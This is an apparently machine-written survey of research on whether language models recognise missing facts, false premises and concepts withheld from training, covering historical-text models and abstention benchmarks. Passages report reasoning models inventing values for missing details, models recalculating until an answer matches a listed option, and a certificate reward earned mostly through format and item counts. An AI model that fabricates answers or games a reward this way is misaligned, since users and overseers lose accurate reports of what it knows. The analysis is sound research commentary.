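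The researchers tested whether Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters, make this retreat. They took about 4,500 facts, such as people's birthplaces and companies' headquarters, and replaced the real names with invented ones that sounded similar. Pythia's training data are public, so they could check how often a sample of the names appeared there. The real names typically appeared hundreds of times or more, and the invented ones hardly ever.

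In models with more than two billion parameters, a probe could tell real names from invented ones with an AUROC above 0.90. Another probe could predict whether the model was about to complete the sentence with something specific or general. Although the models contained both kinds of information, they overwhelmingly gave specific completions, whether the name was real or invented.

Srinivas and colleagues then compared the models' surprisal for correct general endings and wrong specific ones. Surprisal is higher for text to which a model assigns a lower probability. Small models assigned higher probability to the general endings, but larger ones favored the specific endings, even for invented names. Adding more context about the person strengthened this tendency.

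These results are limited evidence about chat assistants. Pythia models are trained only to continue text, and in an encyclopedia "was born in" is usually followed by a place. Nothing in that training favours declining to name one, whereas assistants are trained to decline. The probe may also have detected something other than familiarity, because another language model wrote all the invented names and they may share a recognisable style.

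*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) shows how much such shortcuts can matter. Wagner tested five chat models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on SelfAware, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions. Probes on the models' internal activity separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99. But a classifier that used only each question's word counts, without a language model, reached 0.87 because the unanswerable questions were often philosophical and used different vocabulary.

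Wagner then used real questions from the internet forum Reddit, some of which rested on a false premise. An example would be "Why does the Sun go round the Earth once a day?" On these questions, the word-counting classifier fell to 0.59. The internal signal also fell, to between 0.69 and 0.78, but still did better than asking the models directly whether the premise was sound, which gave 0.67 at best.

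Even a signal of this quality can improve a model's answers. Llama 3.1 8B did not openly challenge any of the false premises by default. When the prompt told it to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of them, but also 57% of the sound ones. In one case it said that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, was not an antibiotic. Wagner then gave the instruction only when the probe suggested a problem. This made the model far more selective, and it challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound ones.

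### When every word is familiar

Wagner also asked Gemma 2 2B about real and invented countries, and the model's ordinary confidence in its answers distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.90. On the questions with false premises, the confidence of all five models was close to chance, with AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.58. Unlike questions about invented countries, which contain an unfamiliar name, questions with false premises can consist entirely of familiar words.

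Questions about recent events also often look familiar. *Do Large Language Models Know When They Lack Knowledge?* (2026) reports testing eight models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on 502 questions about events in late 2024, after their training. One question was "Who won Best Actor at the 59th Golden Bell Awards?" A model may know a lot about earlier Golden Bell Awards, so the name may not seem strange. The models almost never responded that they didn't know when the prompt contained only the question.

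Models did considerably better when told to say if they lacked the necessary knowledge. GPT-4o then reached an F1 score of 78%, which combines the share of unknown questions it caught with the share of its admissions of ignorance that were correct. But the known questions came from an older collection, so a model could have done well just by noticing that a question was about something recent. The missing item was also usually a fact, such as the name of a winner, rather than a concept.

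A model can therefore notice an unfamiliar name because the name is in the prompt, and a false premise if it knows something that contradicts it. A missing factor may provide neither clue. Suppose a language model learned only from texts written before anyone discovered the gene variant. A doctor asks how likely a 60-year-old patient with normal blood pressure is to recover on the drug. The model knows the drug and every other word in the question, and nothing it has learned contradicts the question, so it should have neither clue.

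If the doctor adds the variant's name from a test report, the model may well flag it as unfamiliar. But it might also flag a harmless new brand name for the drug.

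## What do models do when a concept was kept out of their training?

A withheld concept is one that a model's training data leave out, either by design or because the data end before the concept existed. When a model fails on a rare term, an observer can seldom tell whether it lacks the concept or only a fact. This is easier to tell with models trained only on old texts. If the texts end in 1875, researchers know from the dates that the training data contain nothing about aeroplanes or the internet, and don't have to infer this from the model's answers.

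A modern model playing a Victorian is no substitute for a model trained without later concepts. Broadstreet's *History LLMs*, an article on models trained on historical text, points out that no prompt fully removes a modern model's knowledge of what came later. Such a model can avoid mentioning aeroplanes, but it still has the concept.

The dates show what a model has read, but not every idea it could form. A model might build a new concept from older ones, much as people did with the global greenhouse effect.

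### Real and invented history in Classical Chinese

In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 318 million parameters on Classical Chinese, the literary language of China from antiquity to the early twentieth century. They removed all Latin letters and Arabic numerals from the training texts. They did not train the model further as an assistant, so it only continues text.

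Their main measure was perplexity, which is surprisal on another scale:

perplexity = 2^(average surprisal in bits per token)

A perplexity of 32 corresponds to 5 bits per token, as if the model were choosing among 32 equally likely tokens at each step.

The researchers wrote three groups of 92 prompts about Chinese history. The first described real events, and the second described invented ones, such as a Tang emperor's order to conquer the Arab Empire. The third added an invented act to a real event. In one example, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination of 1057, which is true, and then presents the art of flying. The model's mean perplexity was 31 for real events, 75 for invented events and 133 for real events with an invented act. The real prompts occurred at most once in the training texts, so the model was not just repeating memorised sentences. But perplexity varied widely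 within each group. If the scores followed bell curves, a random invented event would have a higher perplexity than a random real one about 77% of the time.

Chen and colleagues also generated 30 to 50 continuations for each question in a set, and counted phrases such as "I do not know" and "I have not heard of it". These phrases appeared in 3.5% of the answers to unfamiliar questions and 8.3% of the answers to familiar ones. The likely reason is that ministers in the old texts often say "this foolish minister does not know" out of politeness before giving a detailed answer, and the model learned the phrase along with the kind of question it usually follows.

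The two percentages are averages over seven snapshots of a single training run, which are not independent, and the researchers call the difference suggestive. The evidence that hedging did not increase with knowledge is stronger. As training went on, the perplexity of invented events rose from 1.21 to 1.50 times that of real ones, on a small set of prompts, while hedging on unfamiliar questions stayed between about 2% and 8%. Seven English and Japanese models without assistant training gave similar results. The English ones, the largest of which gave the population of Mars as 6.6 billion, hedged about 4% of the time on both kinds of question, and the Japanese ones almost never did.

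Perplexity can therefore rise even when the answer expresses no doubt. But the invented history is weak evidence about how models handle missing concepts, because poets, examinations and flying all appear in the old texts and only the combination is new. Testing that requires questions about modern things absent from those texts.

### The internet and Bitcoin in Classical Chinese

Chen and colleagues asked about modern things and report a mean perplexity of 570 for these questions, compared with 229 for ordinary Classical Chinese prompts. The results for individual questions do not support the idea that the model detected the missing concepts, although the averages suggest it. The table shows the six modern questions they print, with one about water for comparison.

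| Question | Perplexity | Subject of the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is the internet? | 4,304 | Trial manufacture, transport and the punishment of officials |
| What is Bitcoin? | 4,204 | Jade that feudal lords present to their ruler |
| How does one make a computer? | 105 | A method that uses cups and fingers |
| What is a mobile phone? | 100 | People's different strengths |
| What is artificial intelligence? | 65 | Wisdom, and knowledge of good and evil |
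| What is outer space? | 30 | The great void from which all things come |
| Can water burn? | 2,420 | Gentlemen who seek profit |

Four of the six modern questions have a lower perplexity than the average ordinary prompt. A detector with its threshold at 229 would miss all four and reject the question about water, which an ancient reader would understand. The average perplexity of the six is about 1,470, so the reported 570 must come from a different set of questions or another kind of average.

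Wording probably explains much of the variation. The questions about artificial intelligence and outer space follow a common formula in old Chinese texts, beginning with "Someone asked" and ending with "The answer is", and these predictable characters lower the average. The questions about the internet and Bitcoin are only five characters long, and the strange term makes up three of them.

The model answers all six questions fluently and never says that it doesn't know. Its answer about Bitcoin suggests that it works from the familiar parts of an unfamiliar name. The Chinese name consists of three old characters, of which the first can mean "compare" and the last once meant a ceremonial gift. Both characters reappear in the answer, which compares the gifts of lords of different rank. The invented medical terms that chat models were willing to explain were also made of familiar parts.

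### A computer described as a diseased lung

In *TIMECAPSULE*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on mostly British texts from 1800 to 1875 and prompted it with three modern terms. It described an aeroplane as something "quite useless in open air" and wrote of the internet that the sea "is its great enemy". For "computer", it produced "the right lung is enlarged and hypertrophied infiltrated with pus".

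Grigorian and Yaghoobian interpret this last answer as a logical inference within a Victorian world. They argue that the model went from computers to lungs because Victorians associated computing with statistics, and statistics with records of disease and death. They call this ontological repair: rebuilding an impossible concept from the concepts the model has.

The evidence for this is limited to one output for each of three terms. About 7% of the training documents were medical, so a weak model could end up describing a lung in response to almost any prompt. Testing whether prompts about computers produce descriptions of lungs unusually often would require many answers about computers and as many about carpenters. The word "computer" also wasn't new in 1875, since it already meant a person who does calculations. The model may therefore have had the word's older meaning but not its modern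 one, in which case the prompt contained no unfamiliar term.

### Surprisal at later events

Other studies measure how surprisal changes when a text describes events after a model's cutoff, the date when its training texts end. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe Talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English texts from before 1931. They gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a *New York Times* feature and averaged its surprisal for each decade. Surprisal rises for events after 1930, most noticeably for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off.

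*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rise for TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on texts from 1700 to 1913. The curve for a modern model, Llama 3.1 8B, stayed roughly flat on the same events, so the rise doesn't come from later events being harder for every model to predict.

In a Chinese experiment, *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained Lüshi, a model with nearly a billion parameters, on 12,262 books selected as written before 1840. Liu then tested it on official annals, compiled by historians between 1914 and 1927, that relate events year by year from 1645 to 1911. Since some passages are hard for any model, Liu divided Lüshi's surprisal by that of a modern model, Qwen2.5-7B. This ratio was 0.96 for events up to 1820 and 1.33 for events after 1840, which is 1.38 times as high.

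Liu then trained smaller models on different selections of books. One was trained on the same texts as Lüshi-1840, and its relative surprisal rose by a factor of 1.33. Another was trained on those texts plus 2.7% more, mainly court records from after 1820 and books from after 1840, and its relative surprisal rose by a factor of 1.16. The two models gave almost the same results for every decade up to the 1810s and diverged in the 1820s, where the extra court records begin. The position of the curve therefore depends on which sources the training texts include. Lüshi's curve starts to climb about twenty years before 1840 because the court chronicles in its training texts stop in 1820.

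Surprisal depends on a text's style as well as its content. A third small model, trained without books from the Qing dynasty (1644 to 1912), had 17% higher surprisal on events after 1840 than the model trained on texts up to 1840. Neither model's training data covered those years, but the 1840 model's data included far more Qing official prose.

High surprisal after a cutoff therefore shows that a model hasn't read about those years, but not whether it recognises a gap or what kind of gap it is. An election won by an unknown politician and the launch of the first website might produce equal surprisal in Talkie, but only the website requires a new concept.

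### Asking directly about the unknown

Luo and colleagues also asked the 1913 model directly about 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. They asked, "Do you know about the following event", followed by a description, and told the model to explain the event and give the year if it did. This wording allowed the model to honestly answer "no" for anything after 1913.

The scoring ignored such answers, however. Another language model judged only whether each reply contained correct information that was not already in the question, so "No, I do not" and a made-up story both scored zero. The version of TypewriterLM with the most instruction training gave correct information about 20% of the 576 events before its cutoff and 0.6% of the 1,168 later ones, which should be absent from its training data. Luo and colleagues do not report how many of the other roughly 1,160 answers about later events were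 admissions of ignorance. Sorting these answers would be an easy way to learn more, although most of the events, such as wars and treaties, involve new facts rather than new concepts.

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to studying withheld concepts. Its benchmark has 866 questions set in the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930, and 62 of them have no answer that anyone at the time could have known. One asks what a 1924 radio textbook would give as the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna. Such antennas did not exist until the 1940s, so the right answer is "insufficient information", which the prompt offers as a possible reply.

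The concept of an antenna was kept out of Talkie-1930's training, unless a later text got into its training data. The published scores combine these 62 questions with 172 others that test knowledge and reasoning. The chat version of Talkie scored 22.6% on the combined group, or about 53 of 234 questions, so it must have failed some of the 62 and may have failed all of them.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1%, so it missed only about nine questions in the whole group and must have answered most of the 62 correctly. But a modern model's training data includes ferrite rod antennas, so it succeeds by working out what a writer in 1924 could not have known. That is a different skill from detecting which concepts it lacks itself.

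All these questions also name the missing thing, but an answer can depend on a concept that the question doesn't name. One example is "What keeps the Sun hot?" Physicists proposed around 1920 that the Sun fuses hydrogen into helium. A model trained on texts up to 1913, which contain other explanations such as slow contraction under gravity, could confidently give one of those. *Chronologic* would probably count that answer as correct for 1913, because it rewards answers that fit the period.

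### Later texts that slip in

These experiments depend on keeping out text written after a cutoff date, but later text has leaked into most of the models. An earlier, smaller version of Talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws he signed. Levine and colleagues say that the current version also has some knowledge of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

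Luo and colleagues traced some leaks to journals that libraries date by their first issue. TypewriterLM may have learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia from a passage in a series on American mineral resources, which began in 1882 and was still appearing after 1918. A first version of the model could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because later volumes of the *Journal of the House of Representatives* were dated 1789, the year it began.

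Undated books are harder to filter by period. Liu initially assigned each Chinese book to the dynasty whose name appeared first in its opening lines. This put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth century, because his surname is also the name of a dynasty. When Liu prompted the resulting model with "The fire-wheel carriage is", using a mid-nineteenth-century word for a train, it continued "what is now called a train". After Liu redated and cleaned the books, a new model continued "so named because it has the force of fire". One might expect the second answer from a model that lacks the concept, since it explains the name from its parts and expresses no doubt. Liu chose this example from fourteen prompts to illustrate the change, so it does not show how common such answers are.

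The cleaned books still contained some later material, including 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor in a single medical classic. None of Liu's tests on the model revealed this material, so researchers have to search the training texts for a concept and cannot rely on the model's behaviour to show that it is absent. This also applies to the study by Chen and colleagues, who drew mainly on one of the collections that Liu used but did not date the books. They searched for phrases from their history prompts but do not report searching for the modern terms. Bitcoin is very unlikely to appear in Classical Chinese texts, but Liu found fragments of web pages in a few files.

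### Weak models and training that rewards an answer

The models are also weak, partly because far less old text survives than modern text exists online. Luo and colleagues tested Grigorian and Yaghoobian's model on their event questions, and it got none of the 394 events before 1875 fully right. A model that fails on material it has read will also fail on topics it has never read about, so a strange answer about the internet is little evidence of how lacking the concept affects it. Talkie does much better but still gets only 34.5% of earlier events fully right.

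These models also had little opportunity to learn to admit ignorance. The Classical Chinese models and Grigorian and Yaghoobian's model only continue text, and in most books a question is followed by an answer. TypewriterLM had instruction training, but Luo and colleagues made the main training set by taking passages from old books as answers and having language models write a question to fit each one. Every question in that set therefore had an answer, and the model saw few examples, if any, of a question it should decline.

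Talkie's training has the opposite problem, because it involved modern models. Levine and colleagues began with old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used one of Anthropic's Claude models to judge Talkie's replies and another to hold conversations with it. Talkie's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 on a five-point scale. The researchers accept that this training makes Talkie's behaviour less true to its period, and report that the smaller version spoke in lists afterwards. If Talkie said it had never heard of something, it might have learned from Claude when such a reply sounds right.

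Chen and colleagues conclude that models do not learn to say "I don't know" from predicting text alone and need explicit training to do so. Their results support this for eight models with up to 1.6 billion parameters. But a model that never says it lacks a concept might still represent that lack internally, just as larger models have features for unfamiliar names. None of these studies looked for such a representation.

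### Removing one topic from a modern model

Developers can also keep a concept out of a model by filtering one topic out of modern training data. In the best-known example, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. They also trained a model on the unfiltered data. The filtered and unfiltered data differ in one topic, so this comparison is cleaner than one between a Victorian model and a modern one, where the whole language and period differ.

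The filtered models scored closer to chance than the unfiltered one on multiple-choice questions about the removed topic. The researchers wanted to make models safer, so they measured how much the models could still answer. The models had to pick one of the options, so the test cannot show whether they would otherwise have said that they lacked the knowledge.

The filtered models could still use the removed information when the prompt supplied it. Something similar happened with Talkie and computer programming, which did not exist in 1930. When a prompt included a few Python programs, versions of the model could sometimes write new ones, but only very simple ones. In the most impressive case, the prompt contained a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and the model wrote the decoding program by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. A prompt meant to test whether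 a model lacks a concept can therefore supply part of the missing information.

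## Can a language model say which kind of ignorance it has?

A user who gets the reply "I don't know" can't tell what to do next. If the question left out a detail, the user can supply it. If the model lacks a fact, a search may find it. If the model lacks a concept, the user may need to ask somebody else, and should also be wary of the model's confident answers on the same subject. Researchers have therefore built tests in which a model must do more than refuse, for example by asking for the missing detail or labeling the source of the doubt. Models can do some of this, but these tests involve missing information that the models could already represent.

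### A detail missing from the question

Suppose a vet prescribes prednisone at 5 milligrams per kilogram, and the owner asks a model how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. This example comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. A model that can do the multiplication has the concept of weight and lacks only the dog's weight, like the fuller model in the drug example before the gene test.

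Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some questions lacked a detail, while others rested on a false premise or had no known answer. To create maths and science questions with missing details, the researchers deleted everything before the final question in standard problems. They measured how often each model abstained when it should have. This ranged from nearly always, on a dataset called Known Unknowns, to almost never, on a set of medical questions called MediQ. Model size made almost no difference, even between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

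Training models to reason made them worse at this. The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that abstention fell by an average of 24%. It fell even on maths and science, which such training emphasises. The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a problem but then gave a definite answer, sometimes inventing a value for the missing detail. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models' internal states indicate whether a problem is solvable, but the models fail to abstain when it isn't.

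A likely cause is that this training rewards right answers, and every training problem has one. Instructions describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models.

AbstentionBench counts a plain "I don't know", a caveat, and a request for missing information, such as a dog's weight, as abstentions. A high score would therefore show that a model can detect a problem with a question, but not that it can identify what is missing.

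These models are also old, and newer ones differ widely. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) tested 14 models on the same questions and combined several measures of honesty about ignorance into one score. Scores ranged from 0.31 for GPT-4o mini to 0.81 for Claude 5 Sonnet, although the automated scoring exaggerated the differences relative to human judgments. Models with similar scores could differ in when they answered and how confident they were.

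### Choosing the one fact to ask for

In *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025), a model has to identify the missing detail. In a simple example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has now. If x₀ is the number she started with, x₁ the number she ate and y the number left, then:

y = x₀ − x₁, with x₁ = 1

The problem is underspecified because these statements don't determine y. Learning x₀ would determine y, so the model should ask how many eggs Janet had at first. Every underspecified problem in the benchmark has at least one variable whose value alone would determine the answer. The model chooses its question from a list of the problem's variables.

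The benchmark has four parts: school word problems, the same kind of problem written as equations, logic puzzles and planning problems. The logic puzzles give rules about a person called Alice, such as "if Alice is jittery and strange, she is stubborn", and ask about another of her traits. In the planning problems, the model must find the shortest way to rearrange some blocks from an incomplete description of their positions. The table shows how often four models chose a right question when the prompt contained no worked examples.

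| Model | Word problems | Equations | Logic | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 91% | 98% | 50% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 85% | 97% | 37% | 47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91% | 95% | 30% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 97% | 27% | 24% |

The school problems were easier partly because they had only three or four variables on average, compared with 38 in the logic puzzles and 46 in the planning problems. But a standard search program, searching up to ten steps ahead, still found a right question in 99.8% of the logic puzzles and 94% of the planning problems.

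To check whether the models were simply bad at logic, Li and colleagues kept only the puzzles that a model could solve once it had the missing fact. Accuracy at choosing which question to ask rose by at most about one percentage point, so models that could use the fact often couldn't tell that they needed it. The same filter usually raised accuracy on planning problems, but the best result was still only 54%.

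The researchers also mixed complete problems with incomplete ones and let the models reply "not sure". About 42% of the planning problems were incomplete, but Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o replied "not sure" to between 0.7% and 4.6% of them when the prompt did not ask for step-by-step reasoning.

Noticing that something is missing was largely a separate skill from identifying it. The correlation between the two was 0.09 for logic, 0.11 for planning and between 0.26 and 0.29 for the school problems. This resembles the difference between knowing that one is unaware of something and knowing what it is. In QuestBench, however, the missing fact is always on the list, so the model never has to think of it. A list for a patient that included "Does the patient carry the variant?" would likewise give the gene-blind model a name for its missing factor.

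### Rejecting every answer on the list

A multiple-choice question can leave out the right answer. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues found that models were biased against choosing "none of the above". Zhi Rui Tam and colleagues confirmed this weakness on a larger scale in 2025, when they tested 28 models on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. When "none of the above" was the right choice, performance dropped by 30 to 50%, regardless of model size. The drop was about 15% for mathematics and 48% for business ethics.

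In the same year, Ahmed Elhady and colleagues replaced a random option in each question of six benchmarks with "none of the above". The accuracy of 18 models fell by 12 percentage points on average. This is an easier test, because the replaced option is usually wrong.

A model can reach "none of the above" by working out the answer and seeing that it isn't listed, or by finding a fault in every option. The first method is easier in mathematics, which may explain the smaller drop there. But *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) describes some models that kept recalculating until their result matched a listed number, when they should have chosen "none of the above" or "something else". This happened in about 29% of Gemma's multiple-choice outputs and 14% of Llama's.

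*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) studies whether language models abstain when every option is invalid and the prompt mentions penalties. Kalai and colleagues proposed mentioning penalties to discourage guessing.

A model may know an answer that is missing from a question's printed options. Suppose a question about the capital of France offers only Rome, Madrid and Berlin. A model that chooses Rome has failed to look beyond the list, even if it would have answered "Paris" to an open question. To test "none of the above" as a catch-all for answers a model has never conceived, researchers would need questions whose right answers the model could not produce in any format. The model could then choose "none of the above" only by finding fault with the options it was given.

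### Is the question at fault, or the model?

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, asked models to give the reason for their uncertainty. Their benchmark, UA-Bench, has more than 3,500 questions, and a model must end each response with either an answer or one of two labels. "Data uncertain" means the question has no single right answer, even for someone with all available knowledge. "Model uncertain" means there is a single right answer, but the model isn't confident of finding it without tools.

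The unanswerable questions include philosophical puzzles and school maths problems with a condition removed. The answerable ones include questions about obscure facts that normally require a web search and problems from mathematical olympiads. "Model uncertain" is the correct label for any answerable question that the model fails to answer correctly, so the correct labels differ from model to model.

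The researchers gave each label an F1 score, weighting the unanswerable questions and the failed ones equally. A model that always blamed the question would catch every unanswerable question, and half its labels would be right, so its scores would be:

F1 for "data uncertain" = 2 × (0.5 × 1)/(0.5 + 1) = 67%

F1 for "model uncertain" = 0%

The table compares this imaginary model with some of the 18 that Ren and colleagues tested.

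| Model | Facts: data uncertain | Facts: model uncertain | Maths: data uncertain | Maths: model uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always blames the question | 66.7% | 0.0% | 66.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.8% | 4.0% | 73.1% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 70.4% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 67.9% | 40.5% | 68.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0% | 29.0% | 57.6% | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o | 78.2% | 66.6% | 82.3% | 80.6% |
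| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2% | 67.4% | 82.5% | 86.6% |

On factual questions, Qwen3-8B did little better than a model that always attributes its failure to the question. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o did much better, especially in maths. The thinking version of Qwen3-235B, trained to reason at length before answering, solved slightly more maths problems than the ordinary version (80.0% compared with 78.9%). But it scored zero for recognising its own limits in maths, while the ordinary version scored 84.8%. Ren and colleagues suggest that reasoning models learn to expect a solution, and attribute their failure to the question when they can't find one. However, thinking raised Qwen3-8B's score for recognising its limits on factual questions from 4.0% to 35.6%.

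Models sometimes mistook missing information in a question for their own inability to answer it, and sometimes did the reverse. In one problem, Marissa makes three quarters as much chocolate in an hour as Ruiz makes in two, and the task is to find their total over 12 hours. The problem doesn't give either person's rate, but models often introduced symbols for the unknown amounts and then attributed the difficulty to their own failure to find the values. Another question was which joke someone had removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a particular leap day. This has a definite answer, but models that couldn't give it often called the question vague.

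The better scores may overstate how well models understand their own limits. The unsolvable maths problems came from ordinary school and competition collections, while the solvable ones that models failed were olympiad problems. A model could get many labels right by attributing its failure to its own limits whenever a problem looked like an olympiad problem, and to the question otherwise. The unanswerable factual questions came from SelfAware, and their vocabulary is so distinctive that Wagner's word-counting classifier could usually identify them.

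Ren and colleagues improved the labels through training. They had a model rewrite maths problems to be either extremely difficult or impossible to answer, and rewarded correct answers and correct labels during training. For the thinking version of Qwen3-8B, the score for recognising its own limits rose from 18.7% to 60.8% in maths and from 35.6% to 54.1% on factual questions, with almost no change in accuracy. When they trained a smaller Qwen model only on answerable problems, both of its maths scores fell. However, the "model uncertain" labels in the training data came from the rewriting, not from the trained model's own failures, so training may partly have taught the models what a very hard problem looks like.

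### Unreliable and absent knowledge

The label "model uncertain" covers both facts that a model sometimes recalls and facts it never learned. Richard Quinn's CI-Bench separates these cases by measuring how often each model correctly answers each of 338 factual questions over repeated attempts. A fact counts as known if the model is right at least 90% of the time, unreliable if it is right 20 to 80% of the time, and absent below 20%.

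The labels varied greatly among the six models. One model had unreliable knowledge on 0.9% of the questions, or about three, and another on 28.1%, or about 95. No question was in this group for all six models.

Five models gave enough unreliable answers to compare their stated confidence. For four of them, stated confidence differed by less than 3 percentage points between known and unreliable facts, while accuracy differed by more than 40 points, so a user relying on stated confidence would have had almost no warning that an answer was unreliable.

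In three models, probes of internal activity distinguished known facts from unreliable ones with an AUROC of about 0.76, while stated confidence and output token probabilities reached only 0.56 to 0.63. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) examines a similar mismatch between internal activity and outputs in five models by inserting a wrong intermediate result into a problem. The correct and altered versions differ only in that value, so a probe cannot tell them apart by topic or style.

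Quinn's probe result concerns known and unreliable facts, so it doesn't show that a model can distinguish unreliable knowledge from absent knowledge. The "absent" category also includes common misconceptions the model has learned, because a model that repeats one every time will be right less than 20% of the time, as will a model that has never encountered the subject.

How often a model expresses ignorance can also depend on the language of the question. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) labels each fact as known, weak or unknown based on eight attempts at it. Llama 3.1 expressed ignorance on 51.5% of the unknown facts in Arabic, but the rate in English was sharply different. The paper also found that the facts unknown to one model were a good predictor of those unknown to a model from another family. Comparing two models, as Ahdritz and colleagues did, will therefore often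 miss a gap they share.

### Certificates that name the missing concepts

*Calibration of Structured Ignorance Certificates for Diagnosing Unknown Unknowns in Reasoning Models* (Sahoo, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to have a model describe its own ignorance. The model produces a certificate instead of an answer, with four fields: the area where it lacks knowledge, the concepts it would need, a search query that might find them, and a number from 0 to 1 for how sure it is of its ignorance.

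Sahoo combined pairs of questions from seven fields, such as physics and law, to create questions beyond the model's knowledge. One combined question is how Newton's mechanics and the Outer Space Treaty together determine who is at fault when satellites collide. The new set had 7,347 questions, each with a list of the concepts it required.

Sahoo then trained the model Qwen3-14B to write certificates, using this reward:

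reward = 0.5 × overlap + 0.3 × min(1, concepts listed / 3) + 0.2 × valid format

The overlap measures how closely the wording of the search query matches the reference list of concepts. A certificate in an invalid format earns nothing, but one in the right format that lists any three concepts, relevant or not, earns 0.5 out of 1. On the 735 test questions, the average overlap was 0.178, which adds only 0.089 to the reward. About 85% of a typical reward therefore came from following the format and listing enough items.

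Sahoo's trained model produced output in a valid format 99.5% of the time and nearly always listed at least four concepts. But on 100 questions, its overlap with the reference concepts was only 0.0436, compared with 0.0421 for the untrained model, and it improved on 27 of the questions. Sahoo acknowledges that matching words is a crude measure, since it gives no credit for synonyms. Even so, these figures provide almost no evidence that training made the model better at identifying what it lacked.

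Sahoo also tested whether a model's answers become less consistent when a question is beyond its knowledge. A probe compared the answers to five wordings of each question and sorted the questions into three groups: ordinary exam questions, harder versions of exam questions, and the combined questions. It was right 44.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The groups were defined by where the questions came from, not by whether the model could answer them, so the probe may have detected differences in style or difficulty.

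The larger problem is that Qwen3-14B, the model Sahoo trained, had also written the combined questions and the lists of required concepts, so it could hardly have lacked those concepts. The instructions for writing a certificate also stated that the question exceeded the model's knowledge, so the model never had to determine whether this was true. Sahoo reports no test on questions the model could answer, where a certificate would have been a mistake.

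The certificates suggest that the model had learned a good deal about the topics. For the satellite question, it listed what reads like an outline of an answer: liability under the Outer Space Treaty, the standard of due diligence in the Liability Convention, methods of avoiding collisions and legal definitions of fault.

A certificate could still help a model that really lacked a concept by describing the gap without naming the concept. A search query such as "causes of different responses to this drug" could work like the family doctor's referral to a specialist. The query would succeed if it found the missing information. Sahoo has not yet connected the certificates to a working search system.

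### The gene-blind model's likely reply

Researchers need to know what is missing to grade these tests, and most of them gave it to the model in the question, the list of options or the instructions. The model then had to find only a value, a fact or a solution, in terms it already had. Some failures in UA-Bench and CI-Bench may have involved an unfamiliar concept, but both benchmarks label failures by whether the answer was right, so the labels would not show which ones.

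If a doctor asked whether the drug would work for a patient and offered the labels from UA-Bench, a language model that didn't know about the gene variant would probably choose "data uncertain", because half of the similar patients it had read about recovered. A model that knew about the variant could reasonably choose the same label, because the doctor hasn't given the patient's test result, but only this model could then ask for the test.

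## Can the distinction be measured?

A model that reports a gap in its knowledge may only be reacting to a hard question or a strange word. To show that the report reflects a missing concept, researchers would have to compare questions that depend on the concept with questions that don't but are otherwise alike. A valid comparison needs four things:

- evidence, independent of the model's answers, that the model lacks the concept
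- comparison questions that are just as hard but need only concepts the model has
- equal accuracy and equal confidence on the two sets of questions
- wording that does not give the gap away by using a term the model has never seen

Suppose researchers train a language model on text after removing every passage about continents moving. They ask it 100 questions whose answers depend on that idea, such as "Why do fossils of the same small reptile turn up in both Brazil and southern Africa?" The model has learned every word in the question, and could answer fairly confidently that a strip of land once joined the two continents. The researchers also ask it 100 hard questions about rocks, fossils and climate that have nothing to do with moving continents.

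### Making sure the concept is missing

A model can repeatedly give a wrong answer even when it has the concept it needs. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six language models definitions and asked for the word. They counted a failure only if a model missed the word in all 21 attempts. For the definition of "unilateralism", Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" every time. But it picked the right word from four options, and produced it in 20 out of 20 attempts when given the first letter. Across the classified English failures, models succeeded 62% of the time with the first letter, compared with 11% when they just tried again. A single letter is too little to teach a model a word, so the models must already have stored most of these words.

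The training data provide better evidence, but only if the filtering is thorough. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) describes an attempt to withhold concepts such as "zebra" and "banana" from a model that handles both images and text. The filter removed captions that named the object and pictures that probably showed it. The language model inside the system still recognised the concepts when prompted on its own, presumably because it had learned them in earlier training.

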